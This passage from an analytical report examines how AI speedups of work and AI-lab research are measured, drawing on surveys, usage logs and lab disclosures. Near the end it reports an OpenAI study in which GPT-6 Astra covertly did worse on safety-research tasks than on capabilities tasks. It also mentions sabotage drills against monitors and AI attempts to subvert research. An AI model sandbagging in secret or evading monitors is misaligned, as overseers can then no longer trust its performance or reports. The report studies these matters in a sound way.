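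Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the savings mainly as leisure on the job, but the share appears smaller in their own figures. If people spent as long at work as before, 1.3 points is perhaps a third to a half of the time a 3.8% saving would have freed. The near-zero correlation may also understate any real link between the two numbers, because workers estimated both themselves and errors in either estimate would weaken the correlation. About half of the users had saved almost no time in the first place.

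Danish workers gave a very different answer. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used a survey from late 2024 that reached 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers. Of those who used AI chatbots, 85% said they had moved the time they saved to other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they had taken more breaks or leisure. (They could choose more than one answer.)

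The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. The Danish survey asked people what they did with the time they saved, and it is awkward to admit taking a break. The Korean survey asked for total hours at work and hours actually worked, so people could reveal their idle time without linking it to AI. The Danish figures also count people rather than hours, so the few who took leisure could account for much of the time saved.

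Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records and found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, ruling out average changes of more than 2%. This fits the Danish workers' account, since moving from one task to another doesn't change the hours someone works. But the records would look the same if workers finished early and stayed at their desks until the end of the day.

None of these surveys looked specifically at AI researchers. Suh and Oh suspect that fixed output targets encourage people to spend the time they save on leisure. Researchers seldom have such targets, and many care about the answer, so they may spend less of their saved time on leisure. This is a guess based on how their jobs differ.

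### Savings that go to less valuable work

A worker who saves time may stay busy and still add little. Futurism quoted Humlum as saying of the time saved on an email that "the important question is, what do I use that time savings for?"

METR (2026) calls a job a "Cadillac task" when someone does it only because AI has made it quick. Such a task adds much less value than you would expect from the time it would have taken without AI. For example, a researcher might spend two hours using an agent to build an interactive dashboard for her weekly test results. It would have taken her 50 hours by hand, so she would never have started. She can correctly say that AI saved her 48 hours, but if she thought the dashboard was worth only slightly more than two hours of her normal work, she gained almost nothing.

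The distortion appears even when people choose their work sensibly. In one of METR's examples, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and making code changes, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour but doesn't speed up writing documents.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents per day | 4 | 4 |
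| Code changes per day | 0.8 | 4 |
| Hours to do this work without AI | 8 | 24 |
| Hours to do this work with AI | 4.8 | 8 |

The work the engineer now does in 8 hours would take 24 without AI, so AI makes it three times faster. The work the engineer did in 8 hours before AI now takes 4.8, which is 1.67 times faster. The gain in value differs from both figures. METR assumes that value is the square root of documents times code changes, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. Value then rises from √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4, a gain of 2.24 times.

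*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models people who divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. Under these conditions, the true gain in value always lies between the speedup on their old mix of work and the speedup on their new mix. The research-cycle formula uses the old mix, so it gives a floor. Most people who are asked how much faster AI makes them probably think of the new mix, which gives a ceiling.

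Technical workers report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them, including 71 researchers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. Even these value estimates may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions about value. METR could look up the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group, though they may have overcorrected.

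Time savings estimated from records of AI use can also overstate the real gain. METR (2026) also analyzed transcripts from seven of its technical staff who used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. It estimated that they were between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks where they used it. The analysis treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because finishing 13 hours' worth of dashboards in one hour doesn't create 13 times as much value.

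### Savings that meet a bottleneck

Valuable work can still be delayed before it produces a result. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, and measured how output changed at each stage of making software. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

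| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Among the same developers, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so the gain a manager reports depends on which one they count. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in releases to later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch, where AI output can't easily replace people's work. They put the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how well one input can stand in for another, at 0.25, which is low.

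To see what 0.25 means, suppose that a release depends equally on code and on the human work around it, and that the human work stays fixed. With *x* times as much code, output rises by a factor of

(½·*x*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

With 2.8 times as much code, this comes to 1.24, and with unlimited code it reaches only 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption, but other weights would give a similar result, because more code adds little once people are the bottleneck.

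Some of the gains may also be lost after software is released. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study didn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of the code in an AI lab's experiments. Less of the gain may be lost there, because the software doesn't have to attract customers.

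A company can get past a review bottleneck by reviewing less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study used records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase.

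A public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, so He and colleagues checked whether developers had done so. The typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. It is less certain how much of the rest came from AI. He and colleagues attribute a gain of 1.46 times to AI, based on comparing developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month. Two stricter methods gave a smaller effect that was not clearly different from zero, though these methods probably understate a benefit that grows with practice.

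The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while its reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, which implies that roughly nine times as many went through without human review. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled much of the gap. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, but that measure would miss many kinds of mistake.

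Something similar may be happening in AI research code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the typical rate for those with signs of AI was 8 percentage points lower. The gap vanished when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. For contributors the study calls fleet operators, the review rate dropped below 30%.

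In other cases, the time one person saves is spent by a colleague. Scientific American reported that engineers sometimes have to help coworkers finish half-working programs that AI wrote, and that low-quality AI submissions are taking up the time of people who run open-source projects. If a researcher saves eight hours but her reviewer spends six extra hours checking the work, the team gains two hours, though a survey of AI users would record eight.

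Computing power is another bottleneck in AI research. Suppose a result needs two weeks of human work followed by three weeks of training a model. If AI makes the people 1.47 times as fast, their part takes 1.36 weeks but the training still takes three, so the whole project is only 1.15 times as fast.

Researchers can sometimes make up for scarce computing power by choosing better experiments, so a fixed waiting time may be too pessimistic. Kwa (2026), in a METR note that some colleagues disagree with, uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that allows for this:

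research speedup = (speedup of people's work)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held constant, making people 1.47 times as productive multiplies the pace of research by 1.24, and making them 1.19 times as productive multiplies it by 1.10. To double the pace, AI would have to make people about 3.5 times as productive. These results depend heavily on the exponents, which are rough guesses. A lab can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI assistance. Under the same formula, tripling computing power in a year would by itself multiply the pace by 1.6.

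### Telling the causes apart

If a company measures a speedup of 1.19 in the 100-hour research cycle, any of the last four rows below could be the reason.

| What happened | AI-assisted work | Other work | Free time | Total hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All saved time went back into research | 8 | 60 | 0 | 68 | 1.47 |
| Workers kept half of it | 8 | 60 | 16 | 84 | 1.19 |
| Reviewing AI's work took 16 extra hours | 8 | 76 | 0 | 84 | 1.19 |
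| Workers spent half of it on charts nobody needed | 8 | 76 | 0 | 84 | 1.19 |
| AI made its share only 1.67 times as fast | 24 | 60 | 0 | 84 | 1.19 |

Two causes can also limit the speedup at the same time, so that removing only one doesn't increase it. Suppose the workers keep 16 hours of each cycle as free time, and the team's only reviewer can review at most one result every 84 hours. If the workers gave up their free time, finished results would wait for review and the speedup would stay at 1.19. If the company hired a second reviewer instead, the workers would still deliver only one result every 84 hours. The company would have to change both to reach 1.47, and after trying either change alone, it might wrongly rule out the cause it had addressed.

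A backlog of unreviewed work would at least show that review is causing the delay. But the backlog may never form, because workers who see work waiting for review have even less reason to hand theirs in early.

Separating the causes would require records from inside a company that follow work from start to finish. In November 2024, a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, seemed to offer such records. The paper reported that scientists at a large materials-science lab discovered significantly more materials after the lab introduced an AI tool, according to The Wall Street Journal's *MIT Says It No Longer Stands Behind Student’s AI Research Paper*. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor championed the paper, and other researchers discussed it widely before any journal had published it.

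Acemoglu and Autor later doubted the paper and took their concerns to MIT. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Privacy rules kept MIT from publishing its review's findings, but The Wall Street Journal's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* reported that Toner-Rodgers appeared to have invented the entire study. MIT's economists have since discussed checking the raw data behind their students' papers. Readers outside MIT had no raw data to check, and the paper had already influenced projections of how much AI would speed up science.

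## What AI labs report about their own research speed

AI labs hold the kind of internal records that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented. Since December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published findings on how AI is changing their research. The figures come from usage logs, staff surveys and an AI model's ratings of the work, and few of them measure research speedup directly.

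### Counting agents, dollars and lines of code

Agent use at OpenAI grew quickly in the second half of 2026, according to figures from the company's logs. Agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday in mid-August and 5.7 per researcher by October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), which covers a second report that OpenAI published in November. Over the same period, the median researcher's daily use of agents rose from just over $600 to $2,400.

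Those dollar amounts are what an outside customer would pay at list prices. If a researcher switches to a model that costs four times as much per token, her spending quadruples even if her token use stays the same. A minority of heavy users also pulls up the totals. In August, the top tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the highest spending in the later report at $23,000. Heavy use extends beyond that group, though. By October, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day.

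OpenAI sells what it is counting, and it repeated the 3.1 figure in a business essay arguing that more capable models make more work worth paying for.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record in August 2026, according to its logs. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, which would allow more experiments with or without agents. Safety rules can affect such counts too. On August 7, OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models and the total hardly changed, so counting only Astra experiments would have given the false impression of a sharp drop in research.

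A more convincing sign is that researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of OpenAI's main support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours because it had better uses for the time. Nobody at OpenAI had an obvious reason to reduce the number of requests, whereas a researcher who wants to look busy can start another agent. The decline suggests that agents replaced some help from colleagues, but it doesn't show how many hours this saved.

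Anthropic's best-known figures measure code output. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." It also says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have less reason to pad their totals than employees on a token leaderboard.

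The eightfold rise is so large that the code must be playing a different role than before. Kwa notes that if the rest of an engineer's job is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and AI cuts that time to zero. They can then do twice as much other work, so if each hour of that work still came with the same amount of code, they would produce at most twice as much code. To produce eight times as much, they would have to write at least four times as much code per hour of other work, unless AI has sped up that work too. Some of the extra code is presumably useful, but the fourth version of a script is probably worth less than the first.

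One of Anthropic's examples shows how hard it is to value such work. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic didn't save four years of anyone's time, because it would never have assigned someone to the job for that long.

### Asking the staff

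Before publishing these counts, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and examined their Claude Code usage logs. In August 2025, the staff said they used Claude for 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that the figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier. Anthropic found respondents through internal channels and by approaching people directly, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part.

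The company's records offer some support, since engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day after Anthropic adopted Claude Code. But much of the reported gain may be work that people would otherwise have skipped. Staff estimated that 27% of what they did with Claude fell into this category, including interactive dashboards and other extras. Take someone who would do 100 units of work without Claude and does 150 with it. If 59% of the 150 involves Claude, that is about 88 units, and 27% of those is 24. Nearly half of the extra 50 units would then be work that nobody had thought worth doing by hand. (This assumes that people had the same units in mind when they answered all three questions.)

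Most staff reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task while producing considerably more. Some spent much longer, often because they had to clean up code they hadn't written and didn't fully understand. Even with surveys, interviews and logs, Anthropic couldn't tell whether staff put the saved time back into research. It might have gone into more engineering, checking Claude's output or "activities outside of work."

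In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. The question was better than most because it covered only the kinds of projects people would have been working on anyway, which should exclude extras such as dashboards. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. An earlier survey reported 50% more output, but the rise from that figure to 300% more is a poor measure of growth because the two surveys used different questions and different groups of staff.

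METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February 2026 risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and noted that its own research had found it hard to get accurate answers to similar surveys. A larger sample would fix only the first of these problems. If everyone forgets the hours they spend repairing an agent's mistakes, surveying more people won't correct the error.

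For the November report, OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. For a team of ten, this implies that six people with agents are about as productive as ten without, so agents make each person about 1.67 times (10/6) as productive. If the six who stayed could also use the computing power of the four who left, the implied gain from agents would be smaller.

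This is far below the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll. The companies and models differ, but the difference in questions probably matters too. People can say that AI quadruples their output without imagining any loss, but to answer OpenAI's question they have to imagine losing four colleagues, who do many things besides produce output. Neither group actually had to give up money or staff.

OpenAI's interviews gave a less favorable picture of agents than its logs did. Researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment. OpenAI sampled some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited those ideas to people. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

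### When an AI grades the work

Logs can show that an agent ran for three hours, but someone has to judge whether it accomplished anything. Because there are thousands of sessions to assess, labs have used AI models to make these judgments.

In its November report, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed researchers' tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

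For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed. It presumably made the November estimates in much the same way. The September charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can make the reported success rate quite different from the true one. For example, if the classifier couldn't judge 30 tasks out of 100, and agents succeeded at 35 of the other 70, the reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

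Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October. A hypothetical agent that succeeds at 70% of monitoring jobs and 20% of coding jobs has an overall success rate of 25% if monitoring makes up a tenth of its work and coding the rest. If researchers learn what it is good at and raise monitoring to half, the rate climbs to 45% without any improvement in the agent. The overall rate can also understate improvement, because researchers who trust agents more may give them harder work. OpenAI found in September that staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

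Doubling an agent's success rate doesn't double a researcher's speed. For example, a researcher might have ten tasks that each take three hours by hand, spend half an hour checking each of the agent's attempts, and redo every failure from scratch.

| | 23% success | 46% success |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Redoing failures | 23.1 hours | 16.2 hours |
| Total, compared with 30 hours by hand | 28.1 hours | 21.2 hours |
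| Speedup on these tasks | 1.07 | 1.42 |

The real saving may be larger, since a failed attempt can leave useful code. A task also doesn't count as an unaided success if the researcher spent even one minute correcting the agent. In the six months before the September report, OpenAI staff intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

Anthropic grades its coding sessions in a similar way, counting a session as a success if a Claude model judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 46% because the two companies sorted tasks differently and used different judges. A model that grades another version of itself may also miss the same errors.

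Some of Anthropic's most dramatic numbers come from set tests rather than daily work. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview made the training code for a small model run about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another, agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could do, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of roughly $18,000. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. These tests show what agents can do once somebody has defined success, and defining success is often a large part of research.

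### A common scale for automation

Figures like these would be easier to compare if labs agreed on what counts as AI research and what it means to automate it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a first attempt. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 US jobs and the tasks each involves, but its descriptions are too broad to track AI research. For example, one task it lists for computer scientists is analyzing problems and developing solutions "involving computer hardware and software."

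Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divided the work of a frontier lab into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analyzing the results, and communicating them. It then broke these into more than sixty tasks, splitting a task in two wherever AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times, and rated each task from 0 to 5. The last column below applies this scale to the researcher's weekly evaluation.

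| Rating | AI's role | In the weekly evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | She does everything by hand |
| 1 | Marginal | A chatbot polishes her page of results |
| 2 | Assists | An agent drafts the scoring code, and she reviews all of it |
| 3 | Collaborates | An agent runs and scores the tests, while she decides which runs to throw out and assembles the page |
| 4 | Leads | She asks for the evaluation, corrects the agent where needed and approves the page |
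| 5 | Autonomous | The page reaches her team with little or no human work |

Epoch admits that its ratings are quite subjective. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case a list of today's tasks would miss what mattered.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) applies this scale to the company's own work. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and none was fully autonomous.

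IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff did these tasks and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

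Since no work was at level 5, at least 64% of it was at exactly level 3. A slightly more generous threshold between "collaborates" and "leads" could therefore raise the 26% figure a lot. If the same model rated both months by the same standard, the rise since February is better evidence than the 26% figure itself.

The index also weights tasks by human working time, as The Rundown AI notes, so the result depends on whether the hours are measured before or after AI speeds up the work. If they are measured after, a task counts for less as AI gets better at it. The researcher's evaluation used to take ten hours of a 40-hour week. It now takes two, which shortens her week to 32 hours if she adds no other work. An agent leads 25% of her work by the old hours but only 6% by the new ones.

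AI leading 26% of the work also doesn't correspond to a particular speedup. If people spent no time on that 26% and nothing else changed, the earlier formula for a partly automated research cycle would give a speedup of 1.35. Whether the actual speedup is higher depends mostly on how much time AI saves in the much larger share of work where it only collaborates.

OpenAI has also used Epoch's categories, to sort the tokens its agents produced. In January 2026, most of those tokens went into research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. The two companies now use the same categories but do not yet measure the same thing, because OpenAI sorts tokens and the other company rates tasks.

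### Estimates of the overall speedup

Labs have said less about the most important number, which is how much AI speeds up their research. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, but would have fit a speedup of 1.2 equally well.

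*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's late-September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more. These estimates are roughly in line with the staff poll. Under the rough formula Kwa used, which allows for limited computing power, a fourfold increase in staff productivity speeds up research by a factor of 2.1, and Anthropic thought four was somewhat too high. However, the agreement would mean little if the company based its estimates on the same staff's impressions.

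In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speedup in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. DeepMind's internal index of model capability had climbed at a steady pace, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When one Gemini 4 model scored above the trend, the lab attributed this to computing power and investment. Yet in late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in recent gains. The situation may have changed in those few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term for any help AI gives its developers.

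A steady index doesn't prove that AI contributes nothing. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab might need more and more help from AI to keep the same pace. If the index accelerates, the cause could be extra staff or computing power rather than AI.

One recent kind of disclosure avoids self-reports. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic responded with its own in December. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Employees can't change that number by exaggerating or keeping quiet. But pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Loss also falls when a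 lab trains with more computing power, so the record alone can't show how much of the improvement came from AI doing research.

### Could lab staff hide automation?

None of these figures measures concealment by lab staff. Any conclusion about it has to be inferred from how labs work and how people behave elsewhere.

Hiding AI use is probably harder at an AI lab than in most offices because the lab runs the models and keeps the logs, although OpenAI's logs miss some use. At Anthropic, automated monitors also check what agents do. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 they covered more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers.

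But these monitors check for dangerous actions, not for how much of a researcher's time automation has freed up. If an agent now does most of her evaluation work, the automation can stay hidden because her manager may never see the evidence, even though the company has recorded every step.

Lab staff also have less reason to be ashamed of using AI. One Anthropic employee volunteered that it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself." Anthropic chose which remarks to publish, but an employee who feared looking lazy would have been unlikely to say this. Lab staff may instead be tempted to overstate how much agents help, especially when their employer is running the survey.

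Researchers might also hide automation because they fear for their jobs. Some of the staff Anthropic interviewed in 2025 wondered whether they would eventually automate themselves out of work, and one OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in coming up with ideas would last. If the typical colleague would give up 40% of the team in exchange for three months of agents, a researcher might reasonably decide not to mention how little of her week her job now takes. But skilled AI researchers are in demand, and another lab might hire her.

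Logs would not show how much time she saves, since they don't record how long the job used to take or what she does with the rest of her day. Time saved may even be easier to hide in research than in a machine shop. Roy's employer could time a worker drilling a standard part, but nobody knows how long a new experiment should take.

Logs are also a poor guide to who did the thinking. An agent might use a million tokens to write routine code and thirty to suggest dropping a line of research, and the suggestion could matter more. So OpenAI's finding that planning accounts for a tiny fraction of tokens doesn't mean that agents have little influence on plans. Anthropic's method could miss that influence too, because a rater working from Slack messages and documents would see a researcher propose a new experiment but wouldn't know that she got the idea from Claude unless she wrote that down.

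Agents may well have ideas worth borrowing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. This doesn't show that the model is a better researcher, since the sample included only moments when the person went wrong. But it suggests that a stuck researcher could often get useful advice from a model. A person whose reputation rests on good judgment has a reason not to mention that help, though some OpenAI staff have credited Codex with key insights.

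Agents can also distort estimates of how much they speed up research. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16% in matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work on the safety tasks, so a lab that relied on its success rates could underestimate how much it could speed up safety research.

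## What outsiders can find out about a lab's speedup

Outsiders can learn about an AI lab's research speedup from the figures it publishes, from public traces such as staff numbers, and from whatever the law makes it disclose. But the lab chooses which figures to publish, very different situations inside a lab can leave the same public traces, and no law described here requires a lab to report how fast its research is going.

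### Reasons to shade the number

Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate how much they have automated because they fear government intervention. Companies may also fear helping competitors. For example, a breakdown of how a lab uses its computing power shows rivals how much computing power the lab has and how productive its research is. In 2024, many leading labs stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for pretraining.

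A lab's safety policy can give it another reason to prefer a low estimate of its speedup. A version of Anthropic's policy from early 2026 sets a threshold at compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year," or twice the old pace. OpenAI's sets one at models that help as much, compared with 2024, as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

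A lab near a threshold of twice its earlier pace can stay under it without lying, by choosing how to measure progress. Suppose it makes 24 months' worth of progress in 13 months by one reasonable measure and in 11 by another. Its pace is then 1.85 times the old one by the first measure and 2.18 times by the second. In August 2026, Anthropic's private estimate of its speedup from AI was just below two. Its threshold uses a different quantity, overall progress compared with an earlier period, and nothing suggests that Anthropic shaded the estimate. But a company with a figure that close to its threshold would have a large stake in its choice of method.

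Labs also have reason to advertise a speedup to investors, recruits and customers. A lab that sells agents would like customers to believe that its own researchers depend on them. Chan and colleagues point out that a trial showing that agents do far better with a person's help could undermine that pitch. Labs with strong results are more likely to publish them.

Selective publication can mislead outsiders even when every published figure is correct. If six labs have speedups of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0, their average is 1.5, but outsiders see an average of 1.8 when only the three fastest publish.

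### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues group their fourteen metrics by how a company would collect them. Five come from experiments:

- AI's scores on research tasks
- trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams
- drills in which an AI with instructions to sabotage research tries to get past the lab's monitors
- tests for misaligned behavior
- the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance

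Two of the measures come from surveys, which ask staff how much AI helps them and how far it shaped major decisions such as launching a training run. Three come from daily operations and track how researchers spend their time, how many defects turn up in AI's work, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The last four are the organization's research headcount, its distribution of computing power, the share of research spending that goes to computing, and the list of actions AI systems may take without human approval.

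Most of these show how much work AI does or how well people supervise it, not how fast the research goes. The fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score comes closest to measuring speed. If a model reaches last year's score with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. But the gain might come from better algorithms, better data or larger training runs, and the number doesn't show whether AI contributed to any of them. It also doesn't show whether the best score the lab can reach has improved.

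The table covers five metrics that bear on speedup more indirectly.

| Metric | Reading that suggests more automation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Research headcount | Fewer researchers, or a wider gap between the most productive and the rest | Funding, the job market, a change of strategy |
| Distribution of computing power | A larger share for the lab's own agents, relative to the share that serves customers | More efficient models, weak customer demand |
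| Capital share of spending | Computing takes up more of the research budget | Bigger training runs, dearer chips, waste |
| Researchers' time | Less coding, more prompting and checking of agents | New priorities from management |
| Staff surveys | People report larger gains | Novelty, or a change in what people count as a large gain |

Flat or rising headcount is weak evidence against a speedup. While AI is taking over only part of the work, people may become more valuable because the lab still needs them for the rest. A lab that AI is speeding up might therefore keep hiring until it has automated almost everything.

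The capital share is simple to calculate:

computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Suppose a lab spends $6 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on salaries and everything else, so its capital share is 75%. The next year, it spends $8 billion on computing and the same $2 billion on everything else, and the share rises to 80%. The extra $2 billion could have paid for agents that now do much of the research or for one larger training run. The lab could also have bought the same computing power as before at prices that had risen by a third.

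Time records would come from software that uses AI to classify what is on each researcher's screen. They would miss an idea a researcher has on the walk home. And if a researcher switches from ten hours of coding to ten hours of checking an agent's code, the records would show more automation but not whether she gets her results sooner.

Surveys can miss the most complete automation. If an agent eventually runs a researcher's ten-hour weekly evaluation from start to finish, she may stop thinking of it as part of her job. She would then leave out those ten hours when she reports in a survey how much time AI saves her on each of her tasks.

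Outsiders can already estimate two of the fourteen metrics. They can get some idea of headcount and hiring from LinkedIn and similar sources, though they have to separate researchers from staff who build products. They can also use public information about spending to estimate how a lab divides its computing power, but only roughly.

Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting for information that labs won't publish. They suggest covering AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the distribution of computing power and the capital share. By their classification, none of the four tracks the rate of AI progress. A government that received all of them would know much more about how far a lab relies on AI, but not whether AI makes the lab faster.

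They suggest that governments might receive only industry-wide totals. This would make companies more willing to report, but it could hide the lab that matters most. If one of five labs doubles its pace and the others don't change, the average pace rises to just 1.2 times what it was.

Companies would also collect most of the data themselves. Chan and colleagues propose that outside organizations run the staff surveys under a standard protocol. This would make it harder for a company to choose flattering questions, but staff would be no better at judging how much time they save.

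### Three labs that look alike

Suppose an outsider knows three things about a lab. It has 1,000 researchers, the same as last year. It has increased the computing power it gives its own agents from 10 units to 30. And its models have improved by 10 points on a capability index, exactly in line with the trend.

The tripling suggests a speedup, but the trend suggests none. The rough formula Kwa used, which combines people's productivity with computing power, shows how both could be true. Here, computing power means only what the lab has left for experiments.

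| | Agents don't help | Agents crowd out experiments | Problems get harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' productivity, compared with last year | 1 | 1.23 | 2 |
| Computing power for agents | 10 → 30 | 10 → 30 | 10 → 30 |
| Computing power for experiments | 90 → 90 | 90 → 70 | 90 → 90 |
| Research done, compared with last year | 1 | 1 | 1.46 |
| Research needed per point of progress | 1 | 1 | 1.46 |
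| Progress | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |

Where agents don't help, neither the lab nor its people work faster, and the agents may be using the extra computing power on dead ends and scripts that nobody needed.

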